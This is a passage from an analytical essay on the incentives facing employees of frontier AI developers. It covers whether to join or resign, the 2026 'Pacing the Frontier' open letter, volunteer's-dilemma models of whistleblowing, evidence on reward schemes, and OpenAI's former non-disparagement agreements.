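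These objections only slightly weaken the case for cheap safeguards, because a monitoring system works whether or not its builder has changed anyone's mind. The argument for staying is therefore fairly good for someone who can put a safeguard in place herself, but much weaker for someone who plans to become influential and eventually persuade the executives to stop.

### The argument for refusing the job

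Ellen argues that safety researchers should not work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind at all. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer uses safety research to make its models easier to sell, which speeds up the race.
2. A visible safety team helps the company to recruit idealistic researchers, reassure politicians and attract customers.
3. Long hours among colleagues on the same payroll bend a researcher's judgement, so she is unlikely to notice when she is doing more harm than good.
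4. A careful person should therefore refuse the job and, if she wants to do safety research, do it elsewhere.

Safety research has improved products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as alignment research. Leike and Dario Amodei both helped develop it, and it did much to turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for.

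The best reply to the charge that safety researchers speed up AI development is that useful safety methods are often useful product features too. A developer has good reason to adopt a method that makes its models follow instructions, and may leave a more expensive one unused. Product engineers would probably have found many of the profitable methods anyway, so safety researchers aren't solely to blame for the acceleration. This reply is less convincing for methods that were hard to find, because a good researcher may have brought their discovery forward by years.

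The claim about judgement is harder to answer, because a person whose judgement has shifted won't notice the change. Before joining, a researcher could write down what would make her leave and give the list to a friend outside the industry. She could also live on a fraction of her salary and keep a social life that doesn't depend on her colleagues. Coxon and Chughtai show that people can still decide to leave after working at a developer, but not how common this is, since employees who talk themselves out of their doubts don't announce it.

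Much of the dispute depends on whether the company would fill the post with someone else. Suppose a researcher's work would prevent 10 units of expected harm but cause 12 by speeding up the product, for a net harm of 2. If she refuses the job, the public is 2 units better off if the post stays empty, but 4 units worse off if her replacement prevents only 6 units while causing the same 12. Taking the job therefore does less expected harm than refusing it if the chance that the company fills the post is above one in three.

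Ellen objects to researchers deciding individually whether to take these jobs. If a whole community of safety researchers refused them, more positions might stay unfilled, and the companies would lose an endorsement that helps them recruit. 80,000 Hours, which advises on high-impact careers and lists jobs at AI developers, replied under the essay that a job at these companies, even outside safety, can be the best step for some of its readers. It also tells readers to take enormous care before joining an organisation that might do great harm. Refusing works best when many people do it, so someone who expects few others to join has a weaker reason to refuse.

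### Who is left after a protest

Hirschman first noticed that departures can make an organisation worse when he studied Nigeria's railways. Competition from lorries should have pushed the railways to improve. Instead, the customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, and the managers no longer had to listen to them.

The same thing can happen to a safety team or a whole company. Suppose 20 of a developer's 100 staff are strongly committed to safety and 15 of them resign in protest. That leaves 5 among the remaining 85, so their share falls from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent. If the company then hires 15 people, 3 of whom are strongly committed, the share recovers only to 8 per cent.

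The change could mislead the company's executives. If 80 per cent of committed staff and 5 per cent of the others would object to a risky release, 20 people would have objected before the resignations and 8 would object afterwards, while the 15 posts were still empty. An executive who counted the objections might conclude that staff had become more comfortable with the company's risks, although nobody had changed their mind.

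Where the leavers go also matters. If all 15 joined a rival with 100 staff, 20 of them committed, the committed share of its staff would rise from 20 to about 30 per cent. That could help if safety is a best-shot good, which depends on the most careful developer. If it is a weakest-link good, which depends on the least careful one, the public is less safe when careful people leave a careless developer for a careful one, even if they are happier there.

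A protest can still be worthwhile if it persuades a government to act or scares the company into concessions. The 20 might win the same concessions by threatening to leave, without giving up their jobs. Once 15 have left, the other five have less leverage.

### Signing together

Staff can also protest without leaving. On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter signed by Nicholas Joseph and other early Anthropic staff. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but do want the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,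 OpenAI, and Meta*).

The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, 867 named and 267 anonymous. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the launch-day list, counts 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories included chief scientists and safety researchers, but also recruiters and salespeople.

Andrew Trask estimated that by that evening about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). His estimates rely on LinkedIn headcounts, and the Google DeepMind figure is probably too high because some Google signatories work elsewhere in the company. The low percentages don't show that most staff disagreed; thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people.

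Employees who speak out together each take less risk because an employer can't easily punish everyone. Suppose a developer would dismiss at most five critics, since losing more would disrupt its work, and each job is worth $1 million to its holder. A lone critic can expect to lose the full $1 million. With 100 signatories, the expected loss is $50,000 each, and with 533 it is about $9,400.

A joint letter also lets people find out what their colleagues think. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed one asking for limits on military uses of AI. They accused the US government of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that a rival would give in. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their reply: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

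An open letter from employees can fail because a few committed people have already left. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd in which each person acts only after a certain number of others have. Suppose that one of 100 employees will sign whatever the others do, another will sign once one person has, another once two have, and so on. All 100 end up signing. But if the employee who needed only one other signature has already resigned in protest, the next still needs two, and the letter stops at one name. Organisers can avoid this by collecting signatures in private and publishing them all at once.

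The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" had even less to fear because their employers were largely on their side. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the letter and that Amodei signed it. An Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with her chief executive, which could even help her career. The letter's broad language also let people sign without accepting any particular view of the danger, according to thezvi, who admires the letter. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the wording played down the danger.

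A signature on a letter is weaker evidence of commitment to safety if the signatory's company endorses the letter. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 staff, 50 are strongly committed to safety. If the company endorses the letter, 40 of those 50 and 60 of the other staff sign, so a signatory has a 40 per cent chance of being strongly committed. If the company opposes it, only 25 of the 50 and 5 of the others sign, and the chance rises to 83 per cent. The endorsed letter may still be more persuasive to a government because it has more than three times as many signatures.

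Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, raised another objection to the executives' signatures. He remarked that the companies belong to the people who run them and "They could just stop", The Next Web reports. A chief executive can slow his own company down, though at a high commercial cost. An ordinary engineer can't, so the charge of hypocrisy hardly applies to most of the signatories.

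Meta's 62 signatories are better evidence of conviction than Anthropic's 533, because Meta's employees could hardly have counted on their chief executive's approval. Meta's chief scientist signed, but on the day the letter appeared, Mark Zuckerberg attacked its position, complaining that the rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Employees who signed may not have known that he would do so.

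The share of signatories who stay anonymous gives a rough idea of how risky people thought it was to sign. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter objecting to confidentiality agreements that kept them from voicing concerns. Six of them (46 per cent) withheld their names, according to The Hill, compared with 24 per cent for "Pacing the Frontier". The earlier signatories were criticising their employers directly, so it makes sense that a larger share withheld their names. Some of the 267 anonymous signatories in 2026 may have feared consequences despite the endorsements, and others may dislike publicity.

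Coxon and Chughtai both signed under their own names and announced their resignations within seven weeks. Leike and Hubinger, who were both working at Anthropic, signed too. So did Joel Pobar, one of the two people who had reportedly moved from Anthropic to Meta during its recruiting drive. The list does not show that one signatory was about to give up his shares and another had taken a better-paid job.

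## Why some employees report and most do not

An open letter needs many signatures to have influence, but one person may be enough to report a specific danger, such as a failed test that managers left out of a safety report. Every other witness then benefits without taking the risk, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to report it.

### Waiting for someone else

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game that fits this situation. Each of N witnesses decides whether to report without knowing what the others will do. If at least one reports, they all gain v, the value each places on having the danger dealt with. Anyone who reports also loses c, which covers the risk of dismissal, lost shares and angry colleagues. If nobody reports, nobody gains anything.

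An employee who would lose more by reporting (c) than she would gain from the problem being fixed (v) does better to stay silent, whatever her colleagues do. This is true of an employee who cares only about her own pay and prospects, because a safer model adds very little to either. The volunteer's dilemma arises only among people who care enough about the outcome that each would report if she were the sole witness. Like Andreoni's pure altruist, they don't mind who reports.

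If such a witness knew that a colleague would report, she would keep quiet, and if she knew that nobody else would, she would report. Suppose the witnesses are all alike and can't agree on who should act. Let q be the chance that any one of them stays silent. Reporting gives her v − c for certain. Silence gives her v unless the other N − 1 are silent too, which is worth v(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. In equilibrium the two must be equal, since otherwise everyone would choose the better one. Therefore

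q^(N−1) = c/v

and the chance that all N stay silent is

q^N = (c/v)^(N/(N−1))

The table shows the results when reporting costs a witness a fifth of what she would gain from it, so that c/v is 0.2.

| Witnesses | Chance that a given witness reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

Each extra witness slightly lowers the chance that anyone reports, because the others become less likely to act and this outweighs her own chance of reporting. Beyond ten witnesses, adding more makes little difference, but how much each stands to lose by reporting still matters a great deal. If c/v doubles to 0.4, the chance that all ten stay silent rises from 17 to 36 per cent. Colleagues who doubt OpenAI's reason for dismissing its three safety researchers may now expect to lose more by speaking to an outside evaluator.

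Diekmann linked his game to what the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané called diffusion of responsibility. In their 1968 experiment, students heard over an intercom what they took to be another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before it ended, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 per cent of those who thought four others were. Individuals were less likely to help when they thought others were listening, as the model predicts. But if five listeners each had an independent 31 per cent chance of acting, there would be about a 16 per cent chance that none of them acted, close to the 15 per cent failure rate for lone listeners. The model predicts that the group would do worse than one person. *Let George Do It* also points out that large groups often overcome free-riding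 in practice.

### A few people who report regardless

One possible reason is that some people don't make this calculation. Suppose 5 per cent of staff report any serious danger they see, whatever their colleagues do, and the other 95 per cent never report. The chance that nobody reports is then 0.95^N, where N is the number of witnesses. This is 60 per cent with ten witnesses and 0.6 per cent with a hundred. Under these assumptions, a report becomes almost certain as more people see a worrying test result.

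A real company probably has some employees who always report and others who weigh whether someone else will. Suppose 5 per cent always report, and the others know this and play the volunteer's dilemma with c/v at 0.2. With ten witnesses, the others rely partly on the committed 5 per cent and cut their own chance of reporting from 16 to 12 per cent. The chance that nobody reports is still 17 per cent, the same as it would be without the committed employees. With 33 or more witnesses, the others stop reporting altogether, and with a hundred the chance that nobody reports is again 0.6 per cent.

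A developer that wants to hear about dangers should therefore let many people see its test results, although it may have good security reasons to restrict access to some of them. If only three people see a result and only committed employees report, the result stays secret 86 per cent of the time. A large staff doesn't help if the committed employees have resigned in protest or all work on a team that never sees the relevant tests.

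People who report regardless of what their colleagues do are not necessarily committed in Sen's sense. Some may want the warm glow of having acted, and others may have a grudge against a manager. Colleagues benefit from the report whatever the motive, but people with different motives respond differently when a regulator changes the rules.

### Why the best policy depends on the motive

Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, examine how readily a regulator should act on tips and how severely it should punish the companies those tips expose. They model competing psychological theories of why employees report and find that the best policy depends on which theory is right. In general, they conclude that the regulator should neither impose the largest possible penalty nor routinely pursue complaints, even if pursuing them costs nothing.

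A larger penalty for concealing a danger can deter a company less if it makes witnesses less willing to report. In an invented example, a regulator can fine a company $10 million or $100 million. If the witnesses want the danger fixed but don't want their colleagues to lose their jobs, the larger fine might cut the chance of a report from 60 to 5 per cent. The company's expected fine would then fall from $6 million to $5 million. If the witnesses have a grudge against the company, the larger fine might raise the chance of a report from 20 to 40 per cent, and the expected fine would rise from $2 million to $40 million.

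Many safety staff at AI developers probably resemble the first group. Some joined because they thought their employer was more careful than its rivals, and they may not want a penalty that helps those rivals. Most also own shares. An evaluator with $40 million in shares would lose $400,000 if a fine lowered the price by 1 per cent, even if nobody found out that she had reported.

Motives also affect how many complaints a regulator should pursue. An employee who reports to ease her conscience may feel better even if the regulator does nothing. Someone who wants the danger fixed will probably stop reporting if nothing happens. Someone who wants revenge may send in trivial complaints if the regulator promises to investigate them all.

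Laboratory experiments suggest that the last two problems are real. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) tested a reporting system in which punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant. Almost nobody reported, and misconduct was more common than with no system. In the experiment in *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018), protecting people who reported led to more reports, but unfounded claims gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which undid some of the deterrence that protection should have brought.

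### What happens when reporting pays

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that investors, auditors and the stock market regulator could not be relied on to detect fraud, and that employees, journalists and industry regulators had important roles. Employees still exposed only about 18 per cent of 216 cases, according to *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020). The figure was 41 per cent in industries where a US law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim part of the money it recovers, and 14 per cent in other industries.

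This large gap doesn't prove that the reward made employees more willing to talk, because the percentages are shares of the frauds that somebody exposed. If employees expose 7 frauds and others expose 43, the employees' share is 14 per cent. If others expose only 10, the employees' share rises to 41 per cent, although no more employees have come forward. Frauds may be harder for outsiders to spot in industries that sell to the government, such as healthcare, which would raise the employees' share in the same way.

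Researchers at Harvard Business School compared lawsuits in US court districts that were more and less favourable to whistleblowers. They found that people filed more lawsuits where they could expect more money, according to *Whistleblower Reward Programs Work, Harvard Business School Study Says*, by the law firm Constantine Cannon. The firm has an interest in that conclusion, but the comparison is a good one because the same federal law applied in every district.

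Rewards look less effective in surveys. Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The incentives matrix*, used survey experiments on a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees to compare the effects of rewards, protection, a duty to report, and penalties for staying silent. In some cases, offering money reduced reporting. Shipman (2015), in *Protections, not money, can boost internal corporate whistleblowing*, describes research in which strong protection against retaliation encouraged employees to report internally, while money did not necessarily do so, or not immediately.

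People in such surveys typically say what they would do in a hypothetical case, so they lose nothing by turning down the reward. Feldman and Lobel's results bear on a "holier-than-thou effect", the tendency to think oneself more moral than other people, and anyone who has it will underestimate how much money would tempt them. Some surveys also don't find that rewards discourage people. In the survey used in *Environmental governance and whistleblower rewards*, people who cared about others responded to rewards for going to the authorities and remained willing to report inside the company.

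### An experiment with real money

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo avoided the problem of imaginary rewards by paying 471 participants in a laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They grouped participants into "firms" of one manager and two employees, who first solved puzzles together to build some loyalty. Six other participants in each session played members of the public. The manager could break the law to double the firm's shared fund, but doing so took $1 from each member of the public. Employees gained from the crime, as staff with shares would gain from a rushed release.

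Each employee decided in advance whether to report the manager if he broke the law. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7, but gave the public nothing back. In some sessions, the employee also received a $5 reward for reporting, for a gain of $2.50 overall. In some, the public could send whistleblowers a smiling or frowning face. The public knew about its losses only in some sessions. The table shows the percentage of employees willing to report.

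| | No messages, no reward | No messages, reward | Messages, no reward | Messages, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its losses | 19% | 59% | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of its losses | 23% | 21% | 18% | 57% |

Across all groups, about 17 per cent of participants were willing to report without a reward and 46 per cent with one. The experiment found no sign that a reward works less well when other people are judging, although Bénabou and Tirole's theory suggests it should, because it makes the whistleblower look greedy. When the public knew about its losses and could send messages, the reward more than tripled reporting.

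The reward made a difference in all but one group, where the public knew about its losses but couldn't respond. Butler and colleagues suggest that money may have displaced a moral motive in that group, but they had not designed the experiment to test this. Each group had only 20 to 34 employees, so chance may also have played a part.

More than half of the employees who were offered the reward refused to report, even though they would have made $2.50 by doing so. The experimenters picked one employee's decision at random and ignored the other's, so these employees weren't waiting for a colleague to report instead. Loyalty is a more likely reason. Employees were less likely to report when their firm had done well in the puzzles compared with their own performance, and they therefore owed more to the others. Bergemann argues more generally that people in a close-knit group are less likely to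 report a fellow member. Safety teams are small and their members often know one another well, so a researcher may find it easier to report a distant executive than a friend who ran a flawed test.

Some people also report because somebody tells them to. In another laboratory experiment, described in *Whistleblowing*, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) found that rewards, fines for staying silent, and a simple command each increased reporting. A command changes nobody's pay, so its effect is hard to explain with the narrow incentives account. A developer could use this at almost no cost by making it part of each evaluator's job to report certain results. That would also weaken the volunteer's dilemma, since everyone would know who was supposed to act.

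The experiment is good evidence that a reward can change people's decisions even when the stakes are too small for anyone to need the money. But a regulator can't use it to estimate how large a reward would persuade an evaluator to report, because she may lose her career, not just the $2.50 that a student loses.

### What whistleblowers say about their reasons

People who exposed fraud by drug companies had far more to lose. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, identified 42 whistleblowers in 17 US cases settled between 2001 and 2009, and interviewed 26 of them. All 26 received a share of the money the government recovered. After legal fees and taxes, the median share was $3 million and the largest was $42 million.

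The whistleblowers all said the reward had not motivated them. Eleven said they had acted from integrity, seven to protect the public or help others, seven for justice, and five to avoid taking the blame themselves, with some giving more than one reason. These answers alone prove little, since people who have received millions of dollars have an obvious reason to deny that they acted for the money.

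Their actions before suing are more convincing. Of the 22 who worked for the company they reported, 18 first tried to fix the problem internally. Someone who mainly wanted the reward would have been foolish to do that, because the company could have hidden the evidence or fired them before they filed a claim. Only six of the 26 had set out to use the law that pays rewards. Others learned of it when they consulted a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or when family or friends encouraged them to sue.

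Eighteen of the 22 insiders said the company had put pressure on them after they complained, and at least eight described devastating financial losses. Thirteen of the 26 whistleblowers had stress-related health problems. The cases took nearly five years on average, and only two insiders still worked in the industry afterwards. The whistleblowers generally thought the money had not been worth the personal toll, yet 22 of the 26 still thought they had done something important. One said she would have been worth a lot more if she had stayed and taken stock options. Many employees of AI developers would have stronger grounds for saying this.

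Ten of the insiders had discovered the fraud after joining a new company, and six more after a promotion. Newcomers haven't yet got used to how a company does things. At an AI developer with a one-year vesting cliff, they own none of their shares during the first year, so the people most likely to notice something wrong may have the most to lose if they are dismissed.

A much larger survey, of more than 42,000 US government employees, supports the claim that morality matters. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* reports that moral concerns predicted reporting better than fear of reprisal or satisfaction with rewards and recognition at work. Dungan (2019) defines moral concerns as concerns about the well-being of others. Unlike interviews with whistleblowers, the survey included people who had not reported. But people who have reported may afterwards describe themselves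 as more concerned than they were, and government employees rarely have millions of dollars in shares to lose.

### Thirty well-known cases

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied past whistleblowers to learn how a government might attract reports about AI. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. Government bodies were responsible for the wrongdoing in 43 per cent of cases and businesses in 53 per cent.

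For each case, the researchers spent between 90 minutes and three hours reading interviews, newspaper reports and academic work, then filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and the wrongdoing. They recorded a motive only if the sources supported it, and tried not to take whistleblowers' own accounts at face value. They also compared each whistleblower's incentives with those of other people, such as colleagues who had kept quiet. Where the sources didn't settle a question, they gave a range. For example, 17 of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation and another three may have, so the range is 57 to 67 per cent.

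| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Apparent moral motive | At least 87% |
| Grudge | At least 33% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| No motive other than a moral one | 7–37% |
| Retaliation | 57–67% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

Most of these whistleblowers had mixed motives. Of the eight with a financial motive, some hoped for an outside reward and some expected their employer to pay them for finding wrongdoing, as an auditor might. Many also had reasons to stay silent. At least 43 per cent feared retaliation, 47 per cent stood to lose friends or standing, and 40 per cent doubted that anyone would act on their reports. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent made their last one outside it.

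The figure of 87 per cent is hard to interpret. Beri and Baker found a moral motive in 26 cases and called the other four unclear, so they never concluded that it was absent. We would expect nearly anyone who exposes serious wrongdoing to disapprove of it. We would need to know whether colleagues who saw the same things and kept quiet disapproved less. Beri and Baker looked for information about those colleagues but found too little to publish.

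Their sample also contains only people who succeeded and became well known. They acknowledge both problems, and think the second probably explains why only 13 per cent sought anonymity. It could also affect the findings on motives. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, paid 47 whistleblowers in 2024, but it protects their identities, so few of them are likely to appear on a public list. Suppose that 100 successful whistleblowers acted for moral reasons and 100 for money. If 20 of the first group became famous but only 3 of the second, 87 per cent of the famous ones would have had moral reasons.

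Beri and Baker reply that studies that did not select famous cases, such as the interviews with pharmaceutical whistleblowers, have reached similar conclusions. But those interviews also covered only successful cases and relied on self-reports, so the two studies share some weaknesses. The finding on retaliation is a little more secure because a dismissal is easier to verify than a motive, though famous cases may be famous partly because the employer behaved so badly.

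### Why they still recommend rewards

Beri and Baker found moral motives in almost all of the 30 cases but still recommend paying people who report. Only four of the 30 people used legal procedures that could have paid them a reward, so the sample can't show what a reward would have done. Money could have been the sole motive in only one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud and didn't work for him.

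Beri and Baker therefore base their case for rewards on other evidence. A 2023 review of experiments found that rewards make people more likely to report, but found conflicting evidence on whether they displace moral motives. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that their tips lead to, and its programme recovered more than $4 billion between 2010 and 2023. Beri and Baker also cite a theoretical result that the best reward is larger when the company gains more by breaking the law and when the whistleblower has more to lose. Both amounts are likely to be large in AI, so Beri and Baker suggest paying more than 30 per cent unless the fines are big enough to make up the difference.

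A whistleblower's reward has to be smaller than the company's fine. If a company paid a $10 million fine and the whistleblower received $12 million, the two could arrange an offence and split the extra $2 million. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes research suggesting that a reward can be too large as well as too small. *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot, 2024) raises the concern that some kinds of reward discourage employers from hiring. Safety evaluators are the most likely to learn something worth reporting, so a developer that feared reports could hire fewer of them or show them less.

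These objections affect how to design a reward more than whether to have one. Reporting has generally gone up where real money was offered, which fits the incentives-only account. But that account can't explain why roughly one in six of the laboratory employees would pay to report, or why more than half of the others turned down money to stay silent. It also doesn't easily explain why some people risked careers in the drug industry without intending to claim a reward. A regulator would miss many reports if it relied on conscience alone. If it assumed that everyone wanted money, it might neglect the people who only want to be sure that someone will act.

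### Dangers that break no law

Rewards of this kind come out of fines, so they are available only when someone has broken a law. A developer may legally release a model that its own evaluators think is dangerous, and an evaluator who reported the release would then receive nothing, because the reward is 30 per cent of a fine and there would be no fine. Beri and Baker's proposal would therefore work best for breaches of specific rules, such as a legal duty to disclose test results or a ban on exporting advanced chips.

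Even then, the fine would have to be large. If the researcher with $7.5 million in unvested shares thinks there is a one in two chance that her employer will identify and dismiss her, her expected loss is $3.75 million. If she would receive 30 per cent of any fine and sees a one in five chance that her report will lead to one, the fine must be at least $62.5 million for her to break even. With a 10 per cent share, it must be at least $187.5 million.

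The danger may also be uncertain. Suppose an evaluator correctly concludes that a model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious accident. In 49 cases out of 50 there will be no accident, and her warning will look like a false alarm. An investigator can eventually confirm fraud by checking the accounts, but nobody can tell from a single release whether a 2 per cent estimate was right. If nine other specialists saw the same result and none objected, she may also conclude that it is less worrying than she thought. Each of them may be drawing the same conclusion from her silence.

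Timing matters more in reporting a danger at an AI developer than in reporting a fraud that has already happened, because most of the harm may still be ahead. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* explains that employees need stronger evidence to persuade a regulator than to persuade their own company's compliance department, and often can't get it until well after they notice the wrongdoing. It argues that people who care about the harm may report internally first because the damage could grow while they collect evidence. An evaluator who wanted a share of a fine would instead have an incentive to wait, since a clearer and more serious violation would probably bring a larger penalty. If the danger is a model that could escape human control, proof could come too late to prevent the harm.

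A government or a charity could instead pay whistleblowers from its own funds, without waiting for a fine. It couldn't wait to see whether an accident happened, so it would have to judge each report by the quality of its evidence. It could also limit the payment to the salary and shares that the person lost. This limit would do little to attract people who hope to get rich, but the payment would help an evaluator who already wants to report and can't afford to.

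## Channels, legal protection and company rules for reporting

An evaluator who is willing to report a danger still needs someone to report it to. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their employer, which warned its own pilots, but no channel carried the warning to other airlines.

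### Pilots who report themselves

The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA still runs the scheme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots, controllers and mechanics can send NASA accounts of what went wrong. NASA's analysts remove anything that identifies the sender, warn the FAA and airlines about urgent hazards, and add many of the accounts to a public database. In return, the sender gets limited immunity. The FAA can still record a violation it learns about from another source, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person wrote to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or anyone the FAA has caught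 breaking its rules in the previous five years.

Suppose a pilot strays from her assigned altitude, and the FAA has a one in ten chance of noticing and suspending her, which would cost her $40,000 in pay. Filling in a report form that protects her from suspension takes perhaps half an hour and saves her an expected $4,000, so she has a reason to report even if she doesn't care about other pilots.

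NASA has received about two million reports. Because people choose whether to send one, the totals don't measure how common a problem is. Reported near-misses might rise because near-misses have become more common or just because more pilots are willing to report them.

An AI developer could copy this bargain for honest mistakes by promising not to discipline anyone who reports their own within ten days. An engineer who accidentally left a gap in a sandbox would then be more likely to admit it. But immunity would not help an evaluator who wants to report that executives ignored a failed test, because she has done nothing wrong.

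### Fear and futility

In a study published in 1996, Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard Business School, found that better-run hospital units recorded more medication errors, not fewer as she had expected. She thought this was because nurses in those units felt able to admit errors. If two units each make 50 errors, and nurses report 80 per cent of them in one and 20 per cent in the other, the unit where nurses report more appears to be four times as dangerous. A developer that praised managers for having few internal complaints would likewise be mistaking a lack of reports for a lack of problems.

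Edmondson called the underlying belief psychological safety, a team's shared view that it is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". In her 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, teams with more psychological safety were more likely to discuss errors and ask for help, and teams that did so tended to perform better. The evidence is correlational, so success may also have made some teams feel safer.

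People also keep quiet because they expect that speaking up will change nothing. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 34 of them had at some point felt unable to raise a concern with a superior. About a quarter mentioned that speaking up would be futile, and about as many feared punishment. The sample was small and came from ordinary workplaces, but many of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied also doubted that reporting would change anything.

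Fear and futility need different remedies. Suppose an employee reports a danger if

pv + R > rL

Here v is the value she places on having the danger dealt with, p is the chance that her report achieves this, and R is the reward she expects. On the other side, r is the chance of retaliation and L is the loss she would suffer from it. A ban on retaliation lowers r, and compensation lowers L. An expert recipient with the power to act raises p. If p is zero, she has no reason to use even a perfectly safe channel.

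(The formula leaves out people like Owen, who reports because he promised to, and anyone hoping that a colleague will report first.)

### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Staff held profit participation units, which worked much like shares, and the company's documents required leavers to sign a release within 60 days to keep units that had already vested. Kelsey Piper, who broke the story in Vox, found that OpenAI had given some people only seven days to sign. OpenAI could also exclude those who refused from its share sales, so they might never be able to turn their units into cash.

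Daniel Kokotajlo left in April 2024 and refused to sign. He risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The New York Times put the figure at about $1.7 million, and Kokotajlo wrote that it was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. On the logarithmic scale used earlier for unvested shares, losing 85 per cent of one's wealth scores about 1.90. That is more than four times what the $250,000 that Coxon could have had by waiting two months would score for someone with $0.5 million.

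Piper's article appeared on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the clause and said he hadn't known about it, but Vox then published company documents containing the clause and his signature. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former staff in writing that it would not cancel their vested units, and released most of those staff from their promise not to criticise the company.

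Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity. He had expected to lose it, so his refusal is still strong evidence against the narrow incentives account. A defender of that account would have to argue that the freedom to criticise OpenAI helped his later career enough to be worth most of his family's wealth to him. It is harder to say whether he acted from commitment in Sen's sense, since he may have thought he would be miserable if he stayed silent.

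The agreement also prevented outsiders from distinguishing former employees who had no complaints from those who had promised not to voice them, or even discovering that such promises existed. The public silence of most people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore almost no evidence of why they left.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo was one of the 13 signatories of "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a June 2024 letter against confidentiality agreements. Sayidali and colleagues explain that existing whistleblower laws were little use to the group, because those laws protect people who report violations, and the dangers the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

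The signatories asked developers to make four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that prevent criticism about risks, or punish critics by withholding vested equity
- to create an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let current and former staff discuss risks publicly, provided they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

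The anonymous channel would make retaliation less likely, and the independent experts would make it more likely that someone acts on a report. The other requests mainly reduce what critics can lose, and none involves paying them.

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to give up their right to government rewards for whistleblowing and to get the company's permission before talking to federal authorities. SEC rules forbid companies from impeding such reports. OpenAI replied that its policies protected staff who made legally protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit process. An agreement that cancels a reward also removes a reason to report.

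OpenAI no longer uses vested equity to keep people quiet, but an employee who objects can still lose her job and her unvested equity. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. As with the three researchers OpenAI dismissed that October, outsiders can't tell who is right, and colleagues deciding whether to speak up can't easily tell either.

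### California's SB 53

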